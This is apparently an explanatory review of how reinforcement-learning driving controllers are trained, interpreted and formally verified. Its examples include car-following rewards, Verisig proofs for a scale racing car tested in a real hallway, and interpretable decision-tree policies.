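# Reinforcement-learning controllers in autonomous driving: the problems of interpreting and verifying them, and the proposed remedies

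## Reinforcement-learning controllers, and what it means to interpret or verify one

Reinforcement learning is machine learning in which software improves its decisions by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. In autonomous driving, researchers use it to train software that follows other traffic, changes lanes, merges or steers. Training produces a policy, which is a function, usually a neural network, that turns what the vehicle observes into an action. The policy acts as the vehicle's controller when that action is a steering angle, an acceleration or a short path to follow.

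A reinforcement-learning controller can drive well and still be hard to approve. Nobody can read its network as a set of rules, and good test results don't show what it will do in situations the tests missed. If the car keeps learning after its release, those results also come from an earlier version of the network.

### Where a learned policy sits

*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) divides a conventional driving system into five stages. Sensors collect raw data, perception finds lanes and objects in that data, and prediction estimates what other road users will do. Planning chooses a trajectory, and control carries it out through the steering, throttle and brakes. An end-to-end design replaces most of this chain with one network.

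Planning has three levels: a route to the destination, a behaviour such as following or yielding, and a trajectory for the next few seconds. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) found that developers mostly use learned methods for the higher-level choices and keep conventional methods underneath as a safety layer. Even end-to-end systems often use conventional controllers at the lowest level. One example is SimLingo, a camera-based model that Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) retrained at Volkswagen's software company CARIAD in *RoG-DAgger*. It outputs a path and a speed profile, which ordinary feedback controllers turn into pedal and steering commands.

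The policy's position in the driving system affects how easily it can be interpreted and verified. A policy that receives a gap in metres has a few inputs with plain meanings, but for one that receives camera images, somebody must first define which images count as "too close".

### Learning to keep a distance

*A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving* (2026) sets out the usual four-part formulation for traffic. The state describes the situation, typically the positions, speeds and headings of the vehicles. The action is what the controlled car does. A transition function gives the next state, and a reward function assigns a number to each state and action. A real car's imperfect sensors capture only part of the state, so *Vehicle Dynamics Embedded World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds observations as a separate element.

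Keeping a distance to the car ahead is about the smallest useful example. Hart, Okhrin and Treiber (2021), in *Formulation and validation of a car-following model based on deep reinforcement learning*, gave their policy four inputs: the car's own speed and acceleration, the speed difference to the leader, and the gap. The action is an acceleration between −9 and +2 m/s², which the policy chooses ten times a second. The reward adds up three terms:

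- a penalty when avoiding a collision would take more than comfortable braking (2 m/s²)
- a bonus, with weight 0.5, for a gap near 2 metres plus 1.5 seconds of travel
- a penalty, with weight 0.004, for jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes

The policy should maximise the expected discounted return, the sum of present and future rewards:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, here 0.95, makes later rewards count for less. At ten steps a second, a reward one second ahead keeps about 60% of its weight, and one five seconds ahead keeps about 8%. By choosing γ, designers implicitly set how far ahead the policy is optimized.

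Training uses a second network to estimate the return that will follow an action. The software adds random noise to the policy's choices so that it tries alternatives. It then corrects the estimates from the results and shifts the policy's weights towards actions with higher estimated returns. The average reward peaked after about 8,900 simulated episodes of 50 seconds each, or about 124 hours of driving behind a leader whose speed varied at random. A smaller network chose an acceleration for the open road, and the car used the lower of that and the car-following policy's acceleration. The car did not crash in the tests, which included a leader braking at 9 m/s².

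Imitation learning instead fits the network to the recorded actions of an expert. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) explains that training minimises errors in the states the expert visited, but when the network drives, its own small errors carry it into other states. Zhong and colleagues measured this mismatch for SimLingo. Near-collisions were scarce in its training data but frequent when it drove, and collisions accounted for roughly 80% of its failed routes.

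Reinforcement learning trains a policy on the states that the policy itself reaches. It typically needs orders of magnitude more experience than supervised learning, according to *OPTED* (2026). It also depends on handcrafted rewards, a drawback that *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) notes in methods that don't use an expert.

### Reading a formula and reading a network

Hart and colleagues compared their network with the Intelligent Driver Model, a car-following rule from 2000 that fits on two lines:

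acceleration = a × [1 − (v / v₀)⁴ − (s / g)²]

s = g₀ + max(0, vT + v(v − u) / (2√(ab)))

Here v is the car's own speed, u the leader's speed, g the gap and s the rule's target gap. The settings are the desired speed v₀, time gap T, standstill gap g₀, maximum acceleration a and comfortable braking b.

The two controllers drive similarly. Across 15 leader trajectories recorded in Naples, the shortest time to collision was 1.99 seconds for the network and 2.04 seconds for the formula, but the network stayed a little further from collision most of the time.

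An engineer can work out much of the car's behaviour by reading the two lines, without running anything. The car stops g₀ behind a stationary leader. At a given speed and gap, closing in faster never makes it brake less, because s can only grow. Raising T makes the car follow at a greater distance. The engineer can also see that the formula is flawed, because the braking it prescribes grows without limit as the gap shrinks towards zero, and no car can brake that hard.

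The network has two hidden layers of 32 neurons and 1,249 adjustable numbers, none of which is the time gap. To change the time gap, Hart and colleagues changed T in the reward and trained another network. They trained three in all, for 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds. An engineer can compute the output for any single state as easily with the network as with the formula, but only the formula shows how the controller behaves across all states. With four inputs, an engineer can still plot slices of the network's behaviour and look for oddities, but can't do even that when the input is a camera image.

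The network reacts to small speed differences, although the reward penalises closing speed only when it is high. Hart and colleagues count this as a strength because reacting early keeps the car out of dangerous situations. But unwanted behaviour could arise the same way, and nobody would find it by reading the reward function.

### Why the behaviour is hard to pin down

The problems begin with the reward, which only partly specifies what people want. The car-following reward above has no term for the car behind, so the controller receives no extra penalty for braking harder than a following driver can.

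Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, tested reward functions from published research by comparing a trip that goes well until the car crashes halfway with one in which the car never leaves its parking space. Of the nine reward functions that allowed the calculation, seven gave the crash the higher total. The researchers also calculated how often a policy could crash before each function would rate it below staying parked. Under the strictest of the nine, driving with 2,000 times the crash rate estimated for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States would still have scored higher than staying parked.

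These were research rewards, one of them for a racing game, so they are weak evidence of what manufacturers use. But all eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had tuned the reward until the resulting behaviour looked right, which tests it only in the situations they watched. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) later found no comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards, only the manual checks that Knox and colleagues had proposed. Recent rewards are still simple stand-ins for good driving. The car-following reward in *Integrated Automated Car Following and Lane-changing control* (2026) penalises departures from a constant time gap but caps the penalty, so all errors beyond a certain size are penalised equally.

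Even with a perfect reward, a policy's behaviour would be spread over many weights. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) contrasts mathematically explicit systems, such as differential equations, with implicit ones that come from data. The reward and the training program also do not determine what the weights will be. In *Comparison of Deep Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Lin, McPhee and Azad (2019) trained a cruise-control policy three times with the same settings, got slightly different policies, and kept the best. Evidence about a policy therefore applies only to the particular set of weights examined.

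Small changes in the input can also change the output more than an engineer would expect. In *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (2025), slight observation noise raised one policy's safety cost, which training is meant to keep low, from about 2 to over 10. Adding learned safety predictions to the inputs kept the cost below 3. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports that random noise shifted the actions of one hardened policy by at most 0.15 and those of another occasionally by more than 0.2.

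A learned policy can also perform worse when conditions differ more widely from those in training. Lin and colleagues compared their policy with the best solution an optimiser could find. The policy's cost-function value was 5.8% above that optimum for starting gaps like those in training, and 17.2% above it when another car had cut in much closer. Model predictive control (MPC), a conventional method that repeatedly optimises a short planned trajectory and applies its first step, showed no such loss. However, the learned policy was more robust than MPC when the simulated car had delays and power limits that MPC's model left out. On a motorway test cycle, MPC's cost-function value was 52% higher than the learned policy's.

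Finally, each action alters the controller's next input. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested driving models on turns at junctions. Four of the models succeeded in 86–95% of turns when judged on single plans from recorded frames, but in only 9–68% when they drove a simulated car, even under a more lenient rule. Rotating the car by 4 degrees at the junction entry, towards the side on which a model was weak, made the models fail about a fifth to a third of the turns they otherwise passed. Moving the car 5 centimetres sideways had almost no effect. These models learned largely from recorded driving. Controllers trained by reinforcement learning should suffer less, because their training includes the consequences of their own errors, but only as far as the simulator resembles the road. The difference between the two, called the simulation-to-reality gap, reintroduces the problem.

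### Interpretable policies and later explanations

A policy is interpretable if a person can follow how it computes its output. The Intelligent Driver Model is interpretable because the equations a person reads are the ones that control the car. An explanation added afterwards comes from a second method, and the policy itself stays opaque. *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (2022) describes two common kinds of added explanation. A surrogate is a simpler model fitted to imitate the policy, and a saliency map marks the parts of the input that most affect the output. One method finds these parts by blurring them and measuring how much the output changes. *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes explanations of single decisions from summaries of a policy's general behaviour.

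The distinction matters when, for example, an engineer fits the two-line formula to the network's accelerations. The fit may be close in ordinary traffic but wrong during an emergency stop, when the car will follow the network, not the formula. *Decisions that Explain Themselves* notes that such methods in general carry no guarantee in new situations.

*Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) lists as an open question how to define and measure interpretability without user studies. A readable rule can also be a bad one, as the formula's unlimited braking shows.

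### Testing, verification and certification

Hart and colleagues tested their policy: they ran it in chosen situations and observed the results. Verification is a proof that a stated property holds in every case that a stated model covers. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, give a small example for a car approaching a stop sign, and the rear of a stationary car would serve as well. With distance d, speed v, maximum acceleration A, braking B and at most ε seconds between decisions, the rule is:

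Accelerate only if 2Bd ≥ v² + (A + B)(Aε² + 2εv).

Otherwise brake.

The inequality holds if the car could accelerate for one more interval and still stop in time. At 15 m/s, with the acceleration limits of the car-following example and ε = 0.1, the car would cover 1.5 metres during the interval and 12.8 while braking, so it needs about 14.3 metres. Whichever action the rule picks, the car can still stop afterwards. The same reasoning applies to each later decision, so it establishes that the car can stop in time throughout a trip of any length, which no number of test drives could establish.

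Fulton and colleagues name three assumptions behind the proof: the system knows the relevant positions, at least within an error bound; the designer has a complete model of what every vehicle might do; and the equations of motion are accurate enough. If a wet road halves B, the car is unsafe even though the proof is still valid.

A neural network controller is harder to verify. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, point out that checking only a network's inputs and outputs ignores the car's motion. Analysing the network and car together usually covers only seconds of driving. Their method first proves that a set of permitted accelerations is safe for unlimited time, then checks that the network outputs only accelerations in that set in every state the proof covers.

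Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, applied this to two motorway networks trained by reinforcement learning and found many states in which the networks chose unsafe actions. The simulator used to train the networks did not match the written specification used in the proof.

Another approach computes the reachable set, all the states the vehicle could be in at a given time. *NNV* (2020) used this method to confirm that a cruise-control network kept a safe distance when the car ahead started at 29–30 m/s, and to find a violation at 24–25 m/s. That network had five layers of 20 neurons, and *Closing the Loop* (2026) still uses a network that size as a standard benchmark. Driving networks that work from camera images are much larger.

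Certification is a decision by an authority or assessor that there is enough evidence that a system is safe. The authority or assessor can draw on tests and proofs, and has to judge whether their assumptions hold on real roads. Fulton and colleagues argue that driving statistics alone are not enough for certification, because collecting them would take an unrealistic amount of driving and even a slight modification to the system would require complete recertification.

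Verification depends on whether a policy is frozen, meaning its weights no longer change after release, or learns online, from experience gathered while the car operates. Hart and colleagues' test results concern one fixed set of weights. Every online update produces a different function, possibly a worse one. The old evidence still applies only if it covered every function the updates could produce, or if something outside the network keeps the car safe whatever the network outputs.

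## Proving a racing car's steering network safe, and testing it in a real hallway

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) at the University of Pennsylvania examined neural networks trained by reinforcement learning to steer a one-tenth-scale racing car using only laser distances. They froze each policy and computed its reachable sets, the states the car could get into, to check that none was unsafe. They then tested the same networks on the car in a real hallway, so the proofs can be compared with the driving results.

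The analysis is closed-loop, meaning that it covers the network together with the car's motion and its sensor.

### The car, the lasers and the property

The car can reach 40 miles per hour, but the researchers fixed the throttle so that the car's speed levels off at about 2.4 m/s. The network therefore controls only the steering, choosing an angle between −15 and 15 degrees ten times a second. The track consists of hallways joined by 90-degree right turns.

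For the car's motion they used a bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one. With the constants they measured for this car, it comes down to four equations:

x′ = v cos θ

y′ = v sin θ

v′ = 1.633 × (2.4 − v)

θ′ = v tan δ / 0.45

Here x and y are the position, v the speed, θ the heading and δ the steering angle, and a prime marks a rate of change. At full lock, the model car follows a circle with a radius of about 1.7 metres. The complete model also includes a slip angle between the car's heading and its direction of travel, but the researchers set it to zero because most verification tools can't process the arctangent it requires. They saw no significant loss of accuracy at these speeds.

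The laser scanner (LiDAR) sends out rays and measures the distance to the first obstacle on each. A full scan has 1,081 rays, a quarter of a degree apart. In the model, each reading follows from the geometry of the hallway:

reading = d / cos φ

where d is the shortest distance to the wall and φ the angle between the ray and that shortest line. The formula is harmless for a ray that points straight at the wall. For a ray almost parallel to the wall it is very sensitive. With a wall 1 metre away, turning the car by one degree changes a reading at 75 degrees by 27 centimetres, and a reading at 0 degrees by less than a millimetre.

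The property to prove was that a car starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre-wide range in the middle of the hallway stays at least 0.3 metres from the walls for 7 seconds. That is long enough for the car to make 70 steering decisions, take the first turn and get about halfway down the next hallway.

Ivanov and colleagues trained twelve networks that used 21 rays each. They trained six with an algorithm called DDPG and six with TD3, a later variant that makes training more stable by estimating returns with two networks instead of one. Each of the twelve had two hidden layers of 64 or 128 neurons. The reward was 10 points for every step without a crash and minus 100 for a crash. It also penalised large steering angles outside the turns, partly because smooth steering is easier to verify.

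### Enclosing every reachable state

The verification tool, Verisig, comes from an earlier paper by Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018). Tools for checking networks alone mostly work with linear constraints, which can't describe a car that turns. Tools for analysing motion work with differential equations, so *Verisig* turns the network into differential equations too.

The trick depends on the shape of the neuron. A sigmoid neuron adds up its weighted inputs to a number z and outputs σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Now let g(t) = σ(zt), where t is an artificial time that has nothing to do with the car's clock. Then:

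g′ = z × g × (1 − g), with g(0) = ½ and g(1) = σ(z)

Solving this equation from t = 0 to t = 1 gives the neuron's exact output. The equations for all neurons in a layer can be solved at once, and the results set up the equations for the next layer. The same approach works for the hyperbolic tangent, which the racing networks use, but not for the piecewise-linear neurons in many other networks.

The result is a hybrid system, a model that switches between several sets of differential equations. The car moves for a tenth of a second, the laser model computes the distances, the network's equations produce a new steering angle layer by layer, and the car moves again. Verisig passes the whole system to Flow*, an existing tool for computing reachable sets.

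No algorithm can compute these sets exactly for every hybrid system, so Flow* encloses each one using a polynomial plus an interval wide enough to contain the error. Because the enclosure contains the whole true set, the car stays clear of the walls if the enclosure does. If the enclosure touches the forbidden zone, the car may be unsafe or the enclosure may just be too loose.

The enclosures get looser over time because each step starts from the previous step's enclosure. To limit this, Ivanov and colleagues cut the 20-centimetre starting range into 0.5-centimetre slices and analysed each slice separately. Where that failed, they tried slices of 0.2 and then 0.1 centimetres.

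The laser rays add a different difficulty. A ray that passes close to a corner hits the near wall from some positions in an enclosure and the far wall from others. The two walls have different formulas, so Verisig must follow each case as a separate path. Two such rays can produce four combinations and ten can produce 1,024, so the work grows exponentially with the number of rays. New splits can also appear at each of the 70 decisions. Thin slices keep the number of paths down, to averages of between one and three, but leave more slices to analyse.

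### Which networks passed

In 2019 Verisig proved the property for two of the six 21-ray networks trained with DDPG and five of the six trained with TD3. The average time per slice ranged from about one hour to 2.4 hours. The analysis did not show whether the other five networks were safe, because the researchers stopped it after ten hours on the thinnest slices for the four DDPG networks, and the software crashed on the TD3 network.

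*Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020), the published version, reports verifying ten of twelve networks, including all six TD3 networks. The slowest verification took 22,994 seconds per slice, or more than 250 hours of computing for all 40 slices, although the slices can run in parallel.

Adding rays soon made the analysis too slow. Verisig handled one network with 41 rays, taking more than three hours per slice, but the researchers stopped the analysis of 2 of the 100 slices after 24 hours, so 4 millimetres of the starting range remain unproved. Verisig never finished verifying a wider network with 41 rays or two networks with 61 rays. It therefore succeeded with at most 41 rays, about 4% of a full scan.

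Most of the verification time went into the model of the car and, above all, the model of its laser. The network accounted for roughly a tenth of the time in the 2019 results and up to a fifth in the 2020 results with the wider networks. A smaller network would have saved little time unless it also steered more smoothly. Some smaller networks took longer to verify than larger ones because their trajectories split into more paths.

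### Ten runs in each hallway

Ivanov and colleagues then put each of the twelve networks on the real car, in a hallway with the same dimensions as the model. They made ten 7-second runs per network with most of the reflective surfaces covered, and ten more with them uncovered. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall, which is a weaker condition than staying 0.3 metres away.

| Network | Proved safe (2019) | Safe runs of 10, surfaces covered | Safe runs of 10, uncovered |
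|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 neurons, no. 1 | yes | 9 | 0 |
| DDPG, 64 neurons, no. 2 | yes | 9 | 2 |
| DDPG, 64 neurons, no. 3 | no | 10 | 8 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons, no. 1 | no | 10 | 8 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons, no. 2 | no | 7 | 4 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons, no. 3 | no | 9 | 0 |
| TD3, 64 neurons, no. 1 | yes | 8 | 9 |
| TD3, 64 neurons, no. 2 | yes | 10 | 9 |
| TD3, 64 neurons, no. 3 | yes | 10 | 9 |
| TD3, 128 neurons, no. 1 | yes | 9 | 9 |
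| TD3, 128 neurons, no. 2 | yes | 9 | 9 |
| TD3, 128 neurons, no. 3 | no | 9 | 9 |

With the surfaces covered, 109 of 120 runs were safe. Verified networks were safe in 64 of 70 runs (91%) and the others in 45 of 50 (90%), so these runs do not support Ivanov and colleagues' conclusion that the verification result is strongly correlated with safe driving in this setting. The runs do suggest that the model describes the hallway fairly well when the lasers work, since the car then mostly did what the proofs predicted.

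The results were very different in the uncovered hallway. Two verified DDPG networks, nos. 1 and 2 with 64 neurons, were safe in 0 and 2 runs. No. 3, which Verisig could not verify in either version of the study, was safe in 8. The training algorithm was a far better predictor of safety than verification was. TD3 networks were safe in 54 of 60 runs, and DDPG networks in 22 of 60. Among the DDPG networks, the verified ones did worse than the others.

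With only ten runs, even a network that is safe in all of them could have a true crash rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. But chance can't plausibly explain the first network's drop from nine safe runs to none.

### How a verified controller could crash

The proof shows that the car stays 0.3 metres from the walls if it starts in the given range, moves according to the four equations and receives the distances that the hallway's geometry implies. The last condition was false in the uncovered hallway. When a shiny surface deflects a laser ray, the scanner receives no return and registers open space where there is a wall.

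Several rays failed in this way near the turn, so the network received a scan that no position in the modelled hallway could produce. The proof applies only to scans that the model can produce. As with the wet road, the theorem remains true and the car is still unsafe, but here the sensor, rather than the car's motion, departs from the model. Even in the covered hallway, laser faults caused the crashes.

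This simulation-to-reality gap can be measured. The researchers went back to the simulator and removed five rays at random around the corner. The first DDPG network was now safe in 24% of simulated runs, another DDPG network in 51%, and two TD3 networks in 75% and 83%. These results roughly match the pattern from the real hallway, so missing rays are a convincing explanation of the crashes.

Ivanov and colleagues tried to train a network that could cope with missing rays, but neither algorithm produced one. Including the faults in the model would not have let them prove the existing networks safe either, because those networks are unsafe when the faults occur.

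The verification results included a hint of the trouble. In 2019 the two verified DDPG networks passed only with 0.2-centimetre slices, whereas the verified TD3 networks passed at 0.5. Ivanov and colleagues interpret a need for thin slices as a sign that a network reacts strongly to small changes in its input. This is a weak sign, because in the 2020 results the second DDPG network also passed at 0.5 centimetres, yet it had only 2 safe runs out of 10.

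The proof also covers only 7 seconds of driving. Ivanov and colleagues suggest using the track's repeating structure to avoid analysing longer drives, but they did not carry this out. If the car always left one hallway in a state from which the next had been proved safe, the same proof could be reused at every turn.

### Faster proofs, and bounds on what the sensor gets wrong

*Verisig 2.0*, by Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, avoids some of the growth in the enclosures. Drawing an upright box around a thin, tilted set adds a lot of empty space, which the next step treats as reachable. Verisig 2.0 rotates the box to line up with the set. When the error interval gets too large, it also replaces the enclosure with a slightly bigger one that has no error interval and grows more slowly afterwards.

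On the racing car with 21 rays, this cut the time for one 0.5-centimetre slice from 52,021 seconds to 3,411. On a single processor core it took 3,654 seconds, so almost none of the gain came from parallel computing. An hour per slice is acceptable before release, but too slow for methods that compute reachable sets while the car is driving.

To handle reflections, the analysis needs some account of how wrong the sensor can be, which speed does not provide. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), including Ivanov, returned to the same car model and estimated the errors from data. They used a different controller, in which a network and a filter estimate where the car is relative to a reference path, and a fixed rule then steers fully left or fully right.

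The statistical method, conformal prediction, ranks the largest perception errors from previous drives to bound the error in a new one. If the largest errors from 1,000 drives are sorted in ascending order, the largest error in a new drive under the same conditions is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,001 possible places in the ranking. The 951st value is therefore an upper bound with at least 95% probability. Geng and colleagues computed separate bounds for different regions of the hallway, because errors are larger near the corner, and divided the 5% risk among the regions. Verisig then computed a set containing all the car's possible movements with errors inside those bounds.

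The best versions of the analysis guaranteed, with at least 95% confidence, that the car would stay more than 20 centimetres from the walls for 5 seconds. Each took roughly 150 to 230 hours to compute. This distance would not have been enough to satisfy the 0.3-metre property of 2019. Much of the computation came from the steering rule, because an enclosure that contains both "left" and "right" splits in two. Geng and colleagues merged similar branches to save time. Allowing at most 25 branches per step cut one analysis to 49 hours, but reduced the guaranteed distance to 9 centimetres. With a limit of 100 branches, the analysis took 109 hours and guaranteed 21 centimetres.

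The method assumes that new drives resemble the recorded ones, all of which were simulated, instead of assuming that the lasers are perfect. A hallway with more glass than the calibration drives contained would invalidate the guarantee, as it did the 2019 proofs. With this method, though, an engineer could in principle record calibration drives in the actual hallway, if something other than the lasers measured the car's true position.

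Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) instead analysed the worst case in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*. Working backwards from failure, their method finds the states on a grid from which some sequence of errors within given limits would lead to an accident. They applied it to an aircraft that follows a runway's centreline at 5 m/s using images from a wing camera. A network estimates the aircraft's position and heading, and a short formula turns the estimates into a steering command.

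To set the limits, they compared the network's estimates with the true values on simulated runway images. The aircraft provably stayed on the runway for 20 seconds as long as the limits covered no more than 99.68% of the observed errors. At 99.7% the proof failed, because a worst-case sequence of errors could push the aircraft off the runway. Other settings of the same formula remained safe at that level, so the analysis also helped them choose a better controller.

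The 99.68% is the share of single images on which the error stays within the limits, not the probability of safe taxiing. About three images in a thousand would fall outside the limits. One such image need not cause an accident, but the proof does not cover a trip that includes one. The 95% in the racing-car analysis is lower but more useful, because it refers to whole drives.

### Controllers that steer or brake from camera images

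A formula can give the laser distances for a car's position, but no equation gives the picture its camera will take. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, therefore trained a second network to generate a greyscale image of 96 by 96 pixels from the vehicle's state. The training rewards accuracy mainly in the parts of the image that affect the controller's action. The generated image replaces the camera's in the closed loop, so a verification tool can compute bounds on the states the vehicle could reach.

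In one of the four test cases, a controller trained by reinforcement learning had to brake a car behind a stopped vehicle in CARLA, a driving simulator. The car started 6 to 8 metres away at 6 to 6.4 m/s, with some variation in its brakes, and had to stop within 3.5 metres of the other vehicle without hitting it. The analysis divides the starting states into small boxes and tries to prove for each box that the car always meets the requirement or always violates it.

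After 800 seconds of computing, 55.55% of the starting states were still undecided. Geng and colleagues' other ways of dividing the boxes left 61% to 96% undecided. As with the laser rays, most of the difficulty came from the sensor side. Across the four cases, the image generator and the controller network together caused about 70% of the looseness on average, and the equations of motion caused the rest.

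The results also hold only for the loop with the generated images, as Geng and colleagues state. In the braking case, trajectories with generated images differed from those with CARLA's own images by a measured average of 4.45% of the state range, but the method does not limit how large the difference can get. CARLA's images are themselves simulated, so a proof for a real car would have to account for both the difference between generated images and CARLA's and the difference between CARLA's images and those of a real road.

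### Checking a parking network without the car

Verification takes much less computation if it leaves out the car's motion and examines only the network's outputs. Bellotti, Berta and colleagues at the University of Genoa, with partners at Audi and the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid, took this approach in *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*. Their network parks a simulated Audi e-tron and succeeds in about 96% of attempts. It receives the last five laser scans at once, each with 61 rays, more rays than Verisig could handle.

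The researchers picked three tight situations from successful parking attempts and, for each, specified two kinds of output that would risk a collision. Between two parked cars, for instance, the network must not combine at least 90% throttle with a sharp left turn. They used Marabou, a tool for verifying networks, to check whether the network produced any of these outputs, and found that it never did with the original scans.

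Next they added random noise to the scans and repeated each check 1,000 times. In one series the network chose the forbidden left turn in 11% of cases. Stronger noise often improved the results, because the car then tended to stay still. Nobody had trained it to do that, but Bellotti and colleagues suspect that it learned from heavy collision penalties to move only when the way was clear. They also point out that a stationary car can safely prompt the driver to take over.

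These checks establish far less than the word "verification" suggests. Each query appears to have covered a single scan, so running the network once on that scan would have given the same answer. Marabou can check whole ranges of inputs, but Bellotti and colleagues leave that to future work. People also drew up the list of forbidden outputs by trial in the simulator. A throttle of 85% with the same sharp left turn is not on the list, but the car might still hit the parked car. The racing-car analysis needed no such list because the property it checked was the distance to the wall.

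## Replacing the network with a decision tree

The analyses of the racing car and the parking network try to establish what a finished network will do. Another option is to use a policy that people can read, and a popular choice is a decision tree. This is a set of yes-or-no tests that each compare one input with a threshold, such as whether the gap is under 30 metres. The answers lead to one of the tree's end points, or leaves, and that leaf determines the action.

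There are two ways to get such a tree. In *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*, Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to train trees directly, using a design called the Interpretable Continuous Control Tree (ICCT). In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) first trained a network and then copied its behaviour into a tree.

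### Training a tree and hardening it

Reinforcement learning usually improves a policy by gradient descent, which shifts the weights a little at a time in the direction that raises the expected return. An ordinary decision tree has no useful gradient to follow. Moving a threshold slightly usually changes no action, and when it does, the change is abrupt because a state has moved to a different leaf.

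Earlier researchers avoided the problem with soft tests. A soft test adds up all the inputs with different weights and turns the sum into a probability of going left:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(w·x − b)))

Here x stands for the inputs, w for their weights, b for the threshold and α for the steepness of the test. The tree's output is an average of all its leaves, weighted by the probability of reaching each one. Small changes in w now cause small changes in the output, so gradient descent can train the tree. But the tree is no longer readable, because every test uses every input and every leaf affects every action.

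After training, the researchers therefore hardened the tree. In each test, they kept only the input with the largest weight and replaced the probability with a yes or no. The hardened tree is readable, but it is a different policy from the one they trained. In Paleja and colleagues' lane-keeping task, a soft tree's score fell from an average of 465 out of a possible 500 to −43,526 after hardening.

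Throughout training, an ICCT chooses every action using hard tests and treats them as soft only when the software calculates how to adjust the weights. Paleja and colleagues illustrate this with a test that has two inputs, 2 and 3, with weights 2 and 1, a threshold of 1 and a steepness of 1. The tree keeps the first input, because its weight is larger, and computes 2 × 2 − 1 = 3. The hard test goes left because the result is positive, which happens whenever the first input is greater than 0.5. The soft test would go left with a probability of 95%. The software uses the slope of the soft test to adjust both weights, so the second input can replace the first if its weight becomes larger.

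Training uses the slope of a slightly different function, so the adjustments are only approximately right. But engineers can read the same tree that was trained and that drives the car. A neural network still estimates future returns during training, but it is not used afterwards.

### From a gap and a speed to an acceleration

Each leaf of an ICCT contains a small linear controller, a formula that multiplies some of the inputs by learned weights and adds a constant. The designers decide in advance how many inputs each formula may use. If they allow none, the leaf always produces the same action.

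An invented tree for following another car, with four leaves and one input per formula, could look like this:

- closing speed above 2 m/s, gap under 30 m: acceleration = −0.4 × closing speed − 0.2
- closing speed above 2 m/s, gap of 30 m or more: acceleration = −0.1 × closing speed
- closing speed of 2 m/s or less, gap under 25 m: acceleration = 0.1 × gap − 2.5
- closing speed of 2 m/s or less, gap of 25 m or more: acceleration = 1.5 − 0.05 × own speed

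Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 24 metres behind a car doing 15 m/s. The closing speed of 5 m/s is above 2 m/s and the gap is under 30 metres, so the first formula applies. It gives −0.4 × 5 − 0.2 = −2.2 m/s², which is moderate braking. By Paleja and colleagues' counting method, this tree has 21 parameters, compared with 1,249 in Hart and colleagues' car-following network.

An engineer who reads the tree can see a serious fault. The first formula does not include the gap, so the car would brake just as gently if the leader were only 5 metres ahead. The car needs about 6.5 metres to reduce the closing speed from 5 to 2 m/s, so it would hit the leader. The engineer could fix this by adding a test for short gaps.

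The thresholds also make the acceleration change abruptly. At a gap of 24 metres, a rise in closing speed from 2.0 to 2.1 m/s changes it from −0.1 to about −1.0 m/s². Near the threshold, a little sensor noise could make the car switch back and forth between these two accelerations.

### How the trees drove

Paleja and colleagues compared ICCTs with neural networks on four simulated driving tasks. In lane keeping, the policy steers along a curving lane and earns up to one point per step for staying in the centre. In the other three, it controls one car among simulated human drivers and is rewarded for keeping the average speed of all the traffic close to a target. Two of these tasks use ring roads, one with a single lane and one with several, each with 21 other cars. The third uses a figure-8 road that crosses itself in the middle, with 13 other cars.

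The table shows average returns over five training runs, with the number of parameters in brackets. The ICCTs have 16 leaves and use two inputs per formula. The copied trees imitate the large network and have a fixed action at each leaf.

| Task | ICCT | Copied tree | Medium network | Large network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 458.5 (125) | 395.2 (46) | 467.9 (407) | 478.2 (69,377) |
| Single-lane ring | 121.9 (125) | 121.5 (46) | 121.8 (709) | 121.7 (77,569) |
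| Multi-lane ring | 1,280.4 (205) | 1,249.4 (122) | 1,239.5 (3,266) | 1,011.9 (83,458) |
| Figure-8 | 1,088.6 (125) | 1,113.8 (46) | 1,077.7 (1,021) | 1,104.3 (73,473) |

The ICCTs do about as well as the networks. On the multi-lane ring, the ICCT leads the best of three networks by about 3%. The headline lead of up to 33% reported by Paleja and colleagues is over the average of the three, two of which did badly. Their other headline figure, 300 to 600 times fewer parameters, is relative to the large network. The medium network did better than the large one on the ring, and it has only 16 times as many parameters as the ICCT in the table.

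In lane keeping, the readable ICCT scored 4% less than the large network. An ICCT whose formulas used all 12 inputs closed the gap, scoring 476.6, but it was harder to read because each of its 16 leaves held a 12-term formula.

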